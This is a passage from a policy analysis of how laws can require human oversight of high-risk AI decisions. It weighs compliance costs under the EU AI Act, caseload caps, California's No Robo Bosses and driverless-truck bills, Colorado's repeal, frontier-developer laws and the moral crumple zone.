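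The cost per AI system depends heavily on quality management. Providers of high-risk AI need a quality management system, meaning documented procedures for designing, testing and correcting their products. CEPS estimated that a new one would cost €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year to maintain. The Center claimed that a small business could face costs of up to €400,000 for one high-risk product, roughly the top of that range plus a year's maintenance. An EU official told Tech Monitor that this was false because the Center had confused the impact assessment with the supporting study. Commission staff also said that most companies making AI already have quality management systems, so including their cost would be misleading.

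The cost of organisational requirements can differ between companies. An insulin pump manufacturer already has a quality management system and would only have to extend it, while a 12-person start-up that sells CV-sorting software would probably have to set one up.

The hourly rates look too low as well. The study values in-house work at €32 an hour, but most experts at its own workshop said this didn't reflect what AI specialists earn. It assumes that outside assessors charge €300 to €400 an hour, while the certification company BSI (2025) lists €545 for extra hours when it changes an AI Act certificate. The study estimates that a new outside assessment takes 49 hours and costs €18,200 in fees. At BSI's rate, it would cost about €26,700. Only six of those hours are for human oversight (two for reading documents and four for testing), which is far too little for a trial with planted errors.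 However, most Annex III systems, including the benefits agency's, need only an internal check by the provider.

### The figure of €23,850 to €40,400

The Commission estimates that compliance costs an additional €23,850 to €40,400 per system for certain high-risk systems, according to Mills (2026) in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*.

The article doesn't name a Commission document, and the range matches none of the main 2021 figures. The supporting study gives €29,277 for the five requirements and €16,800 to €23,000 for an outside assessment. The impact assessment gives €6,000 to €7,000 for suppliers and €3,000 to €7,500 for an outside review of a product's documents. The primary source is still unidentified, so the range can't yet be reliably quoted as an official estimate.

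Even if the range is genuine, it wouldn't apply to the benefits agency's software. Mills says it covers systems already under product-safety and quality-management rules, and that other systems cost more.

### What the 2026 amendments are supposed to save

In November 2025, the Commission proposed amendments that would simplify technical documentation for small and medium-sized companies and slightly larger ones. It expected this to save at least €225 million a year (Eunews, 2025). The adopted regulation keeps the simplification.

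In 2021, the Commission predicted that all the high-risk requirements together would cost suppliers €100 million to €500 million. That is hard to reconcile with a saving of €225 million from simpler paperwork for one group of companies. Either the original estimate was too low, the saving is overstated, or the two figures count different things.

The European Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) gives a larger figure, a saving of up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. That figure covers the whole digital package, including changes to data and cybersecurity rules, and not just the AI amendments. The Jacques Delors Centre, a think tank, calls the projected reduction overly simplistic and one-sided, and doubts that many of the amendments will make the law clearer. The Commission says in its *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) that it can't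 calculate the exact savings from its changes to the GDPR. These include the proposed change to Article 22, so the official figures can't show how much relaxing that restriction would save.

Industry's figures are much higher per company. In its statement *AI omnibus* (2026), the technology trade association DIGITALEUROPE says that moving machinery out of the Act's main requirements saves a typical small manufacturer up to €600,000 in the first year, 20 times the cost per system in the supporting study. New quality management systems may explain much of the difference, but DIGITALEUROPE also campaigns for lighter rules, which gives it a reason to choose high assumptions.

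The same statement includes a complaint that medical devices stayed under both sets of rules. The Commission may still remove some of this duplication. It must specify by 2 August 2027 which AI Act duties it will limit where product law already gives equivalent protection, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

These savings come mainly from reducing the provider's paperwork and avoiding duplicate assessments. They do not reduce the deployer's largest cost under a veto, which is the wages of the people who approve decisions.

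### Who pays

The supporting study assumes that suppliers pass their costs on until developers, deployers and end users each bear an equal share. In practice, how much a supplier can pass on depends on competition. A company with the only good product can raise its price, while one with many rivals may have to absorb the cost.

The total cost also depends on how many customers a provider has. Excluding human oversight, the study's requirements cost a provider about €21,500 per system, or €215 per customer if it has 100 customers. Each deployer needs its own human oversight, which costs €7,764, so 100 deployers would pay €776,400, 36 times what the provider pays. A debate that considers only the burden on AI companies can therefore miss most of the cost.

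Fixed costs are hardest on small firms. The Commission accepts in its summary that a small company with a high-risk product would bear costs similar to a large one's, arguing that a small firm's software can affect millions of people. That is a good reason to regulate the product, but it doesn't make the costs easier for the firm to bear. Voss (2022), a member of the European Parliament, calculated that a €400,000 quality management system would cut the profits of an average small or medium-sized company by 40%, assuming a turnover of €10 million and a margin of 10%. Most of this effect falls in the first year, since maintenance at €71,400 would take about 7% of profits in later years. A start-up without profits, however, would have to raise the full amount from investors.

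Legislators can lower these costs without lowering the standard. Participants in the study's workshop suggested that small firms share the cost of quality management through common platforms, and pointed to Singapore, which subsidises small firms' testing. The Commission's summary proposes supervised test environments and advice centres. Taxpayers usually pay for such support, and they also fund the regulators. The Commission expected each member state to need between 1 and 25 full-time staff for supervision.

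An organisation that saves money on oversight may shift the cost to the people it makes decisions about. The benefits agency's budget would include the €5 million for reviewers, but not the rent that a claimant couldn't pay after a wrong refusal. The agency might therefore choose too little review even where each error costs far more than €662. Similarly, a private lender that wrongly rejects a good applicant loses only the profit on the loan, so it overlooks the applicant's own losses.

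### Caps on the number of cases per reviewer

If reviewers have too little time, a law could limit how many cases each may handle. *The Supervision Paradox* (2026) proposes hard caps on daily caseloads, a ban on approving cases in batches, and approval screens designed to slow reviewers down.

The paper starts from the premises that the law holds people liable for what AI does, that a person can examine only so much in a day, and that economic pressure keeps increasing AI output. Eventually AI produces more than reviewers can examine, and they become responsible for decisions they haven't really checked. The paper concludes that the only reliable way to limit the losses is to slow the AI down to the reviewers' pace, so organisations would have to use AI less in these areas as it becomes more capable.

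The paper's case for using less AI rather than better AI is doubtful. It argues that better models can't solve the problem because their error rate never reaches zero. But if a system makes ten times as many decisions with a twentieth of the error rate, total errors fall by half. Even if total losses rise, a fair comparison must include the errors people would have made in the same cases. The paper also limits its claim to areas where errors do enormous damage and nobody can mechanically check whether an output is correct. That may include diagnosing a patient from ambiguous symptoms, but not comparing a payslip with an income limit.

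A cap could still be useful in a narrower role, because an inspector can check it from the logs and it stops managers from setting impossible targets. At 6 minutes a claim, a handler at the benefits agency gets through 70 in a seven-hour day. These caps would change the bill as follows:

| Daily cap per handler | Time per claim | Handlers | Labour cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 6 minutes | 67 | €5 million |
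| 40 | 10.5 minutes | 117 | €8.75 million |
| 14 | 30 minutes | 333 | €25 million |

A cap of 40 is worth the money only if it improves decisions. If handlers still wrongly overrode 3% of correct decisions, they would have to catch 88% of the AI's errors instead of 60% to keep the threshold at €662. Extra time alone may not achieve that. A single cap would also suit some work badly, since a disputed disability claim takes longer than a simple renewal.

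### When a duty works as a ban

With a cap of 14 claims a day, the agency would save nothing by using AI. It would need as many handlers as before and would also have to pay for the software, so it would probably cancel the contract, even though the law still allowed the system.

In *The red flag for AI?*, Palmer compares human review of every AI decision to Britain's Locomotives Act of 1865, which required a man with a red flag to walk 60 yards ahead of a self-propelled vehicle. The vehicles stayed legal but could go no faster than the man. Palmer would rely mainly on testing before deployment, live monitoring and automatic cut-offs, and keep human review for the small class of decisions that seriously affect an individual. Many claims at the benefits agency are in that class, so the comparison is a better argument against extending the veto to every decision than against using it for those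 claims.

Palmer also suggests using a different AI model as an independent reviewer. This would probably cost far less than €5 a claim, but it wouldn't satisfy a law that requires a human reviewer, and the two models may make the same mistakes.

A veto is more likely to turn into a ban when the AI saves little on each decision. The benefits agency saves €25 of labour a claim, so it can afford a €5 review. Suppose a payment company earns 30 cents on each transaction and uses AI to block fraud. A two-minute review at €50 an hour would cost €1.67, more than five times what the company earns. A strict veto would rule out some uses even if review were free, because a person couldn't approve each action in time. Respondents to the Commission's consultation gave accident avoidance and high-frequency trading as examples.

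Fixed costs can also force small products off the market. A tool that brings in €60,000 a year can't pay for a quality management system that costs €71,400 a year to maintain. Large companies can spread that cost over many products, so tools for the same use remain available, but fewer companies compete to sell them.

A duty can also amount to a ban if nobody can fulfil it. The 2021 proposal required training data to be complete and free of errors. Kretschmer and colleagues objected that this conflicts with how machine learning works, and that effectively demanding perfect data can deter companies from investing at all. The final Act requires such data only to the best extent possible.

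A prohibitively expensive duty removes the uses with the thinnest margins and the smallest providers, whereas an explicit ban singles out the most harmful uses. The provider of a harmful but very profitable system can afford to comply with the duty. The duty does allow uses worth more than the cost of oversight, which may suit a legislature that can't identify those uses in advance. But a legislature that wants nobody to use a system should ban it explicitly, so that people can debate the definition and exceptions.

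## Political support for bans, vetoes and organisational duties

The three options benefit and harm different people, so different people campaign for and against them. At the benefits agency, a ban would keep 333 case handlers in work, but the software company would lose a customer. Under a strict veto, the agency would need only 67 handlers, and the company would make its sale. Organisational requirements would leave work for only a handful of handlers but create work for auditors, analysts and lawyers. Claimants benefit from whichever rule prevents the most wrong decisions, but few know which rule that is, and they rarely organise to demand it.

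If these interests decide which laws pass, bans would probably last where nobody powerful wants to use the AI. Vetoes would probably depend on support from unions and professions whose members would do the reviewing. Organisational requirements would probably weaken after adoption, once companies know what compliance costs and most of the people the rules protect have stopped paying attention.

The cases below fit these guesses fairly well but can't prove them. They are prominent disputes, mostly from the EU and a few American states, not a random sample of AI bills. Bills that die in committee get much less reporting, and a single governor signed or vetoed most of the Californian bills covered here. The cases can therefore show how particular rules were adopted or defeated, but not how often each type of rule succeeds.

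### City bans on facial recognition

San Francisco banned its police and other city agencies from using facial recognition in May 2019. Oakland followed that summer. Boston and Portland, Oregon, did so in 2020, after protests against police violence had strengthened the campaign for bans. Civil liberties groups argued that the technology misidentifies Black people more often and makes it possible to track anyone. The first ban also required little change, because San Francisco's police weren't using facial recognition at the time.

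Some legislators soon changed their minds. New Orleans banned facial recognition in December 2020, but in July 2022, after a rise in killings, the city let police use it to investigate violent crimes. Virginia all but banned it for local police in 2021 and allowed it a year later, subject to conditions such as a minimum accuracy score. California let a three-year ban on its use in police body cameras expire at the start of 2023.

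Police can also get around a ban that stays in force. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that officers in San Francisco and Austin, which both had bans, had asked other forces to run searches for them. In 2025 it reported that New Orleans police had been receiving live alerts from a private camera network, apparently breaching even the relaxed rules.

Bans on police use of facial recognition may never have had majority support outside the cities that adopted them. In a 2022 survey by the Pew Research Center, 46% of American adults thought widespread police use of the technology would be good for society, and 27% thought it would be bad. Crime was rising while the protests faded, so it's hard to say which did more to change legislators' minds.

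### Why the EU could add bans while postponing other rules

In 2026 the EU banned AI that generates child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images, in the same law that postponed the high-risk duties. A surge in sexualised deepfakes, including some made with X's chatbot Grok, prompted the ban on nudification apps, according to Biometric Update's *EU pushes AI Act deadlines for high-risk systems, including biometrics*. Victims could describe what had happened to them, and hardly any respectable company wanted to defend the apps. Large AI companies could accept the ban because general image generators with adequate safeguards remain legal. The high-risk duties, by contrast, would have imposed costs on many ordinary businesses to prevent errors that victims often don't notice.

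Legislators still disagreed about when the ban should start. Soares (2026), in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, reports that the Parliament's lead negotiator, Michael McNamara, thought it could apply from July, while the Council was proposing a date around February 2027. They settled on 2 December. Researchers at the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe warned that verifying consent could threaten people's privacy, because an app might, for example, start collecting identity documents from everyone who appears in a picture.

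The European Parliament approved the package in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. Because members voted on the delay and the bans together, the result doesn't show how many supported each. The bans may have made members more willing to vote for the delay.

One recent Californian ban fits the theory less well, because it passed even though employers are a powerful lobby. From January 2027, employers in the state may not use AI surveillance tools to infer people's emotional states or collect data on their nervous system activity, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. But the ban exempts tools that ensure safety, and it is still unclear how much that exemption allows.

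### Human operators in driverless trucks

The best-known union campaign for a human in the loop is for safety operators in self-driving trucks, who can take over but don't approve each turn. In 2023 California's legislature passed a bill to require operators in heavy driverless trucks for at least five years. The Teamsters union sponsored it and highway safety advocates backed it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom kills driverless truck safety bill, says he trusts the DMV* (2023). Driverless technology companies and chambers of commerce opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, saying existing regulation was sufficient.

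The legislature sent him a nearly identical bill a year later. Newsom (2024), in *AB 2286 Veto Message*, gave fuller reasons for rejecting that one:

- Thirty-five jurisdictions had already authorised testing of heavy driverless vehicles, and California was the only state that actively prohibited them.
- The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) was drafting its own rules, with permits in phases, minimum test mileages and more reporting.
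- His office had offered several rounds of amendments, which the bill's supporters did not accept.

He also denied that the state had to choose between protecting workers and encouraging innovation, but it's difficult to see how it could avoid choosing in this case. Much of the saving from a driverless truck is the driver's wages, and a compulsory operator cancels that saving, so the bill would have worked much like a ban for the companies. Any amendment that let trucks run without a person on board would have defeated the bill's purpose for the union.

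A narrower successor, AB 33, would require a human operator in driverless vehicles that deliver goods to homes and businesses. It passed the Assembly by 57 votes to 7 in 2025, according to Cecilia Aguiar-Curry's office (2025). The bill then moved to the Senate's inactive file, according to the *2025* (2025) page of CARB, the state's air quality regulator.

Meanwhile, the DMV finished its rules and in April 2026 lifted the ban on driverless vehicles of 10,001 pounds or more (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). Before applying to operate commercially, a manufacturer of heavy trucks must complete 500,000 test miles with a safety driver and then another 500,000 without one. It must also answer emergency services within 30 seconds, meet standards for its remote staff and submit a structured argument that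 its trucks are safe. The rules therefore require a safety driver only for a temporary stage, within a wider set of organisational requirements. By August, Aurora and Kodiak were among the first companies with approval to test (Lockridge, *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules*, 2026).

The Teamsters sued the DMV that month. State law requires a full economic assessment of any regulation with an annual impact above $50 million. Riquelmy reports in *Union sues California over plans to fast-track autonomous trucks* that the DMV had put the cost of its rules at $5.8 million, while the union estimates direct costs of almost $288 million in the first year. Much of the union's figure seems to be money that truck companies would invest in California, including wages for test drivers and technicians, so it is a weak argument against the trucks, though it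 may be a good legal one. The union's real concern is the jobs of more than 200,000 truck drivers, which it says the technology could eventually eliminate.

The union also raises safety concerns, citing robotaxis that blocked emergency crews and stalled during a blackout in San Francisco. William Riggs, who studies autonomous vehicles at the University of San Francisco, told the Los Angeles Times (*California regulators rushed their decision on driverless trucks, Teamsters’ lawsuit says*, 2026) that human truckers also fall asleep or drive distracted. He added that the DMV had spent more than a year on proposals, hearings and revisions.

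### The "No Robo Bosses" bills

Unions had more success on automated dismissal, on the second attempt. In 2025 California's legislature passed SB 7, the No Robo Bosses Act, by 45 votes to 17 in the Assembly and 28 to 9 in the Senate. The California Federation of Labor Unions supported the bill, and a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it, partly because it treated independent contractors like employees, according to Law360's *Calif. Legislators OK Requiring Oversight Of Workplace AI*.

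In October 2025, California Governor Newsom vetoed SB 7, a bill to regulate AI in employment decisions. Elletson (2025) reports in *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions* that Newsom agreed unregulated use of these systems can harm workers but called the restrictions overly broad. He objected that employers would have had to notify workers about even innocuous tools, and that a limit on the use of customer ratings could have stopped companies from rewarding their best staff. He also wanted to see first how well forthcoming rules from the state's privacy agency worked. CalChamber (2025) thanked him and asked for a more targeted approach.

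The bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, promised to consider the governor's objections and returned with SB 947. Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect in July 2027. The two bills differ in these ways:

| | SB 7 (vetoed in 2025) | SB 947 (signed in 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Nearly all employment decisions, including hiring and promotion | Mainly discipline and dismissal |
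| Workers covered | Employees and independent contractors | Employees only |
| Notice | Mostly before the employer uses the system | When the employer announces the decision |
| What the reviewer uses | Evaluations, personnel files, peer reviews and work products | Any of these, or the system's own data |

SB 947 contains a real veto. The statute, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), requires an employer that relies primarily on a system's output to have a person corroborate the decision. If that person can't corroborate it, or finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output to discipline or dismiss anyone.

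The law's weak point is that a reviewer can corroborate a system's output with the data behind it, although TechRadar's *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) says that the reviewer must bring separate evidence. Suppose a warehouse system recommends firing a worker for slow scanning, and the real cause is a faulty scanner. A supervisor who checks the scanner's log will find that it matches the system's output. To discover the fault, the supervisor would have to speak to the worker, which the law permits but does not require.

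Enforcement looks stronger than usual in one respect. Once someone shows that the employer used such a system for a disciplinary decision, the employer has to prove that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. But the civil penalty is only $500 per violation. Unions can waive the law in a collective agreement that provides its own protection against algorithmic management, which gives them something to bargain with.

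Newsom may have accepted a human reviewer in dismissals but not a human operator in trucks because a reviewer costs less. An operator has to sit in the truck for the whole journey, whereas a review might take an hour and happens only when an employer wants to punish or dismiss someone. Politics may also explain the difference. When he signed SB 947, Newsom said that California had to do more "in the absence of federal leadership", and AI was a much bigger public issue in 2026 than in 2023.

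### Could these laws work against the workers who support them?

Khan (2026), in *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age*, an overview of American human-in-the-loop laws and bills, sorts them into four groups:

- **Simple human review.** Virginia requires some "human involvement" in critical criminal justice decisions. In some bills, any human review at all frees a company from disclosing that it used AI.
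- **Workers in command.** A federal bill would give healthcare workers the right to override a clinical system when they judge that this is best for the patient. A Californian bill on critical infrastructure would give workers "unimpeded authority" to override an AI model.
- **More weight for human evaluation.** A bill in Washington state would stop schools from disciplining pupils on the basis of an algorithm's prediction unless a person investigates independently. Khan also puts SB 947 here, in an earlier and stricter version that made reviewers compile their own evidence.
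- **Reserved tasks.** An Illinois bill lists nursing tasks that AI may not perform, such as nursing assessments and decisions to discharge a patient.

Unions see such provisions as protection against job losses, and Khan calls them a hard-won victory. But Khan worries that employers will co-opt them. A company could reassure the public that a person takes part in every decision while reducing that person's job to watching an automated process. For example, a nurse who used to assess patients might now only confirm a computer's assessments. Over time the worker might keep the job but lose skills, authority and pay, and still take the blame when the system fails.

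The Californian bills suggest how this can happen during the legislative process. An early draft of the infrastructure bill would have given workers a right to override the model and prohibited performance targets that push them to accept its recommendations. A later version kept the right but dropped the prohibition. Employers would probably resist the right less than the limits on targets, because the right has little effect on them if targets discourage workers from using it.

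Khan thinks the strongest protection may come from detailed rules for single sectors and from collective agreements, which can take account of how people work with the machines. That seems right for workers with unions, but many of the workers most closely managed by algorithms, such as delivery drivers, don't have one. The overview covers the wording of laws and bills, many of which are not yet in force or were never adopted, so it can't show how often co-optation happens.

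### How the EU's organisational duties slipped

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk AI, blaming late standards and slow member states. Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen said that standards and guidelines had to be ready first and denied that the EU was backing down, TRT World reported.

Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the AI Act for the Parliament, thinks the public debate blamed the standards too much. In *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus* (Caroli, 2025), she points out that they are voluntary, since a company can show compliance in other ways. But the Act can't work without national authorities to enforce it, and many member states hadn't finished setting theirs up, so on this account some of the governments that voted for the delay had helped make it necessary.

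The Commission's first version would have applied the duties earlier if the standards were ready. Caroli noticed that this gave companies a reason to delay the standards, which they help write. The final law removed that incentive by setting fixed dates.

The proposal also created a deadline. The Commission could have postponed the duties in a short separate law, but it included the postponement in a larger package. The original duties would therefore apply unless the Parliament and the Council agreed on the whole package by 2 August 2026. They reached a provisional deal in May, and the Council adopted the law on 29 June (Pala, 2026, *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations*). It entered into force six days before the deadline. Such a tight timetable makes it risky for anyone to hold out for changes.

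Critics blamed lobbying. Soares cites an analysis by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate influence, which found that 69% of the Commission's meetings in 2025 were with business groups and 16% with non-governmental organisations. At one consultation event, the organisers used electronic polls to ask which provisions were "unnecessarily burdensome and costly for industry". The meeting figures show who had access to the Commission, but not whether it would have acted differently without those meetings. Companies also have more to ask about because they have to comply with the rules.

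Some delay was probably coming even without business pressure. The lawyer Joerg Heidrich considered the August 2026 date practically impossible to meet, according to The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity*. Business influence is easier to see in changes that late standards can't explain. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* article lists several, including the removal of duplicate requirements for machinery, a narrower definition of "safety component" and lighter rules for somewhat larger companies. Business did not get everything, because the final law kept providers' duty to register Annex III systems they consider exempt from the high-risk rules, a duty the Commission had wanted to drop.

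The duties do not apply to systems already on the market until their design changes significantly, so the delay also exempts more systems. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the Parliament, told Soares that this rewards companies for launching early, especially with the riskiest systems, which have the most obligations. The incentive is real, but its size is uncertain, because a provider that freezes its design to avoid the Act may lose customers to rivals that keep improving their software.

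In Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo complains that the amendments gave companies more time without removing the burden. The standards are still unfinished, and they are supposed to fit healthcare, policing and education alike. Too few assessment bodies are qualified under both the AI Act and product law. A start-up that doesn't know which assessments it needs may still not know in December 2027. Raposo argues that this uncertainty favours companies with plenty of lawyers and money and doesn't protect fundamental rights. Raposo does praise the ban on intimate images because it fixes a specific, demonstrable problem.

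Lagodinsky and Raposo disagree about how much the EU should demand, but both can be right about the delay. Job applicants go without protection until at least December 2027, and companies that sell hiring software still don't know exactly what they will have to build.

### What became of Colorado's AI Act

Colorado went further than the EU and repealed its organisational duties before they applied. Its 2024 AI Act would have required companies that use high-risk AI to assess its impact, run a risk management programme and take care to prevent discrimination. According to Mondaq's *What To Know About Colorado's Repeal And Replacement*, the industry and Governor Jared Polis, who had signed the act, soon said it went too far. The legislature delayed the start from February to June 2026. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop the law.

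On 14 May 2026 Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which largely follows the proposal of a working group he had convened. It drops all three of those duties, as National Law Review's *Colorado’s New AI Act Targets Automated Decision-Making for Consequential Decisions* (2026) explains. The remaining provisions are mostly rights for the person affected. According to National Law Review's *Colorado’s SB 26-189* (2026), a benefits agency in Colorado would have to tell applicants in advance that it uses the system. If it refused a claim, it would have 30 days to explain the decision and the system's part in it. The claimant could then correct wrong data and ask for review by a trained person with real authority to override the output.

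Colorado gave up duties to prevent errors and kept a human review that starts only when someone complains. This is weaker than a veto, as is review on request under the GDPR. It's also much cheaper for companies, since most people who receive a refusal probably won't ask for a review. But some changes hurt business, as the new law has no exemption for small companies and no safe harbour for those that follow a recognised risk management standard.

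Colorado's AI law takes effect on 1 January 2027, with fines of up to $20,000 per violation, and only the state's attorney general can enforce it. Mills (2026) reports in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that in October 2026 enforcement was suspended because of the xAI lawsuit, and the attorney general was about to hold a hearing on detailed rules.

### Why duties on frontier developers have done better

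California, New York and Illinois have all adopted organisational requirements for the companies that build the most powerful AI models, so such requirements do not always weaken under pressure. The Paypers described the three laws in November 2026, and the law firm Morrison Foerster covered the Illinois law in July. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in September. Reuters reported the accord's first deadlines in December.

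| Measure | Start | What developers have to do | Legally binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report incidents within 15 days | Yes |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | Yes, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 | Yes |
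| White House accord | September 2026 | Form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December | No |

These laws apply to a few very large companies. New York's covers only developers with annual revenue above $500 million, for whom a compliance team is a small expense. The largest of them had also published safety frameworks before any state required them. Colorado's 2024 act would have applied to banks, landlords, hospitals and employers across the state, which gave many more businesses a reason to oppose it.

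The White House accord calls for outside auditors about a year before Illinois will require audits, but TechRadar describes it as only "morally binding". A company that misses a deadline risks embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger. The accord could lead to a law or give the companies an argument that they don't need one. It's too early to tell, since its first deadline hasn't passed. Neither the accord nor the state laws would do much to help someone the benefits agency wrongly refuses, because they regulate model developers, not the agencies that use the models.

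### Public opinion and the call for human control

An AP-NORC poll found in October 2026 that most American adults think AI is developing too fast. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, 71% opposed letting AI make final hiring decisions and 7% supported it. In a Eurobarometer survey published in February 2025, 84% of Europeans said AI at work needs careful management to protect privacy and ensure transparency.

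These large majorities don't show which option people want. Someone who opposes final decisions by AI might be content with a recruiter who approves the software's shortlist, or might want to ban the software. The questions also omit drawbacks such as slower decisions or higher taxes. The EU still postponed its oversight duties a year after the Eurobarometer result. Few people other than the companies that will have to obey Article 26 follow its start date.

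Politicians can also win support for human control without choosing between bans, vetoes and organisational duties. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, according to the Prime Minister's Office. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

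The proposal leaves unclear whether control means a ban on some systems, a person who approves each decision or a well-staffed oversight team. That vagueness may help to get 20 governments to sign, but each could then interpret control differently. Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham had indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, although a parliamentary committee had asked for such a bill in September. Britain's latest law on automated decisions, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, instead relaxed the restrictions on them.

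## Which oversight duties a law can realistically impose

A promise that humans will always keep control binds nobody until a law sets out who must do what. Its drafters should start from the principle that people must be able to perform the duties they are given. A case handler at a benefits agency who has five minutes per claim can't investigate each one thoroughly, even if the law requires it.

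Some duties prescribe steps, such as opening the payslip before confirming a refusal. Others prescribe a result, for instance that no more than 1% of refusals may be wrong. Claimants care about results, but these are harder to inspect than steps, and a careful person can miss a target through bad luck.

A law that punished handlers for every missed error would eventually punish all of them. Suppose a handler reviews 80 claims a day and the AI gets 2% of them wrong, which makes eight errors in a five-day week. A handler who catches 60% of errors would catch all eight in only about one week in 60. Even an excellent handler who catches 90% would miss at least one in more than half of all weeks.

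Unlike an individual handler, the agency controls the software, the staffing and the workload, and it can stop using the system if it can't meet the target. Luck also largely averages out over a million claims. So it makes sense for the law to require results mainly from organisations and prescribe steps mainly for individuals. A clinic that uses an AI tool 50 times a year is an exception, because it has too few cases to measure a result, and the law would have to prescribe steps for it too.

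The handler's duties also depend on the agency's. A handler can open the payslip only if the agency provides access to it and enough time to read it. If the agency doesn't, the handler lacks some of the conditions that *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* sets out for effective oversight, and the law should hold the agency responsible for the error the handler missed.

### The moral crumple zone

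In practice, blame often falls on the nearest person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares that person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Similarly, an operator who had little control over a technological system takes the blame, which protects the system.

Elish's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Maintenance workers trying to clear a blockage accidentally cut off part of the cooling system. The reactor shut down automatically, as designed, but a relief valve then jammed open and cooling water drained away. Emergency pipes couldn't replace it, because someone had left their valves closed after a test two days earlier and nothing in the control room showed this.

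The control room also had no gauge that directly measured the water level in the reactor. Operators inferred it from the level in another tank, which stayed full, and concluded that there was too much water. They switched off the remaining pumps, and more than a third of the uranium core melted.

Newspapers blamed human error, relying on statements from the plant's management and officials. The operators had made serious mistakes, as Elish acknowledges. But managers had known about the blockages for weeks, chosen not to shut down the reactor, and told workers to cut corners when testing valves. The designers had built a control room that misled the operators.

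Green describes a similar case involving AI. Police in Detroit arrested a Black man because of a face match that was clearly wrong. The three companies behind the technology blamed the people who used it. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the force disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective should have checked the match, but the force's leaders had decided to give detectives a tool that was nearly always wrong.

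Green would reduce staff accountability in such cases without removing it. A court could ask whether a competent person with the same information, time and powers would have caught the error. Tests with planted errors would help answer this. If a handler's colleagues catch 60% of similar errors, missing one is ordinary, but if they catch 98%, the handler may have been careless. The law could also require the agency to record who approved the system and who set the workload, so that investigators can look beyond the person who clicked "approve".

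### Five tests for choosing an option

Some uses should be illegal however well people oversee them. For the rest, five questions help to choose between a human veto and organisational requirements, and sometimes show that neither will work:

- How many decisions does the system make? A person can approve 20 dismissals a month with care, but not 4,000 claims a day.
- How much time passes before harm occurs? A reviewer needs time to understand the case as well as to press a button.
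- Can someone reverse the harm? If so, correcting errors afterwards may be enough. If not, the check has to come before the output takes effect.
- Does the reviewer know something that the AI doesn't? A reviewer with the same data and less skill will probably add errors.
- Can anyone measure the errors? If so, the law can set a result for the organisation to achieve. If not, it can prescribe only steps, and nobody will know whether they work.

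A strict veto suits decisions that are few and hard to reverse, with a well-informed reviewer. Organisational requirements suit decisions that are numerous, reversible and measurable. The difficult uses are those where decisions are numerous, fast and irreversible. The answers below are typical ones, and a particular system may differ:

| Test | Benefit claims | Biometric identification | Medical imaging | AI agents that act in many steps |
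|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of decisions | 4,000 a day | Thousands of faces, but far fewer matches | Up to hundreds of scans a day at one hospital | Possibly hundreds of thousands of steps a day |
| Time before harm | Days | Minutes | Minutes to weeks | Sometimes less than a second |
| Reversibility | Back payments fix most wrong refusals, but not an eviction | An apology may settle a brief stop, but not a night in a cell | Often impossible after a missed diagnosis | Depends on the step |
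| What the reviewer can add | The claimant's account and missing documents | Identity papers and evidence of where the person was | An independent reading of the scan and the patient's history | Knowledge of what the user wanted |
| Measuring errors | Possible, using the original documents | Possible for false matches, but missed people require a trial | Partly possible, using specialists and later scans | Possible only where someone can check the finished work |

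For benefit claims, the law could require a caseworker who can contact the claimant and see the documents to decide any refusal that the system flags as doubtful. The agency would have to measure the error rate in a random sample of the rest and restrict the system if the rate exceeded a set limit. Claimants would need a quick review on request, with provisional payments while they wait. The law could also bar the agency from reclaiming overpayments that its own system caused, which would protect claimants who had spent the money in good faith but leave taxpayers with the loss.

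When police use biometric identification, the law should forbid an arrest unless officers have evidence besides the face match, such as an identity document or proof that the person was near the crime. Asking an officer to look at the two photographs again isn't enough. Green cites research on live facial recognition in London, where police judged matches to be correct three times as often as they were. The force should record how each stop ended, report its share of false matches, and suspend the system if that share exceeds a set limit. It could have volunteers walk past the cameras to estimate how many wanted people the system misses.

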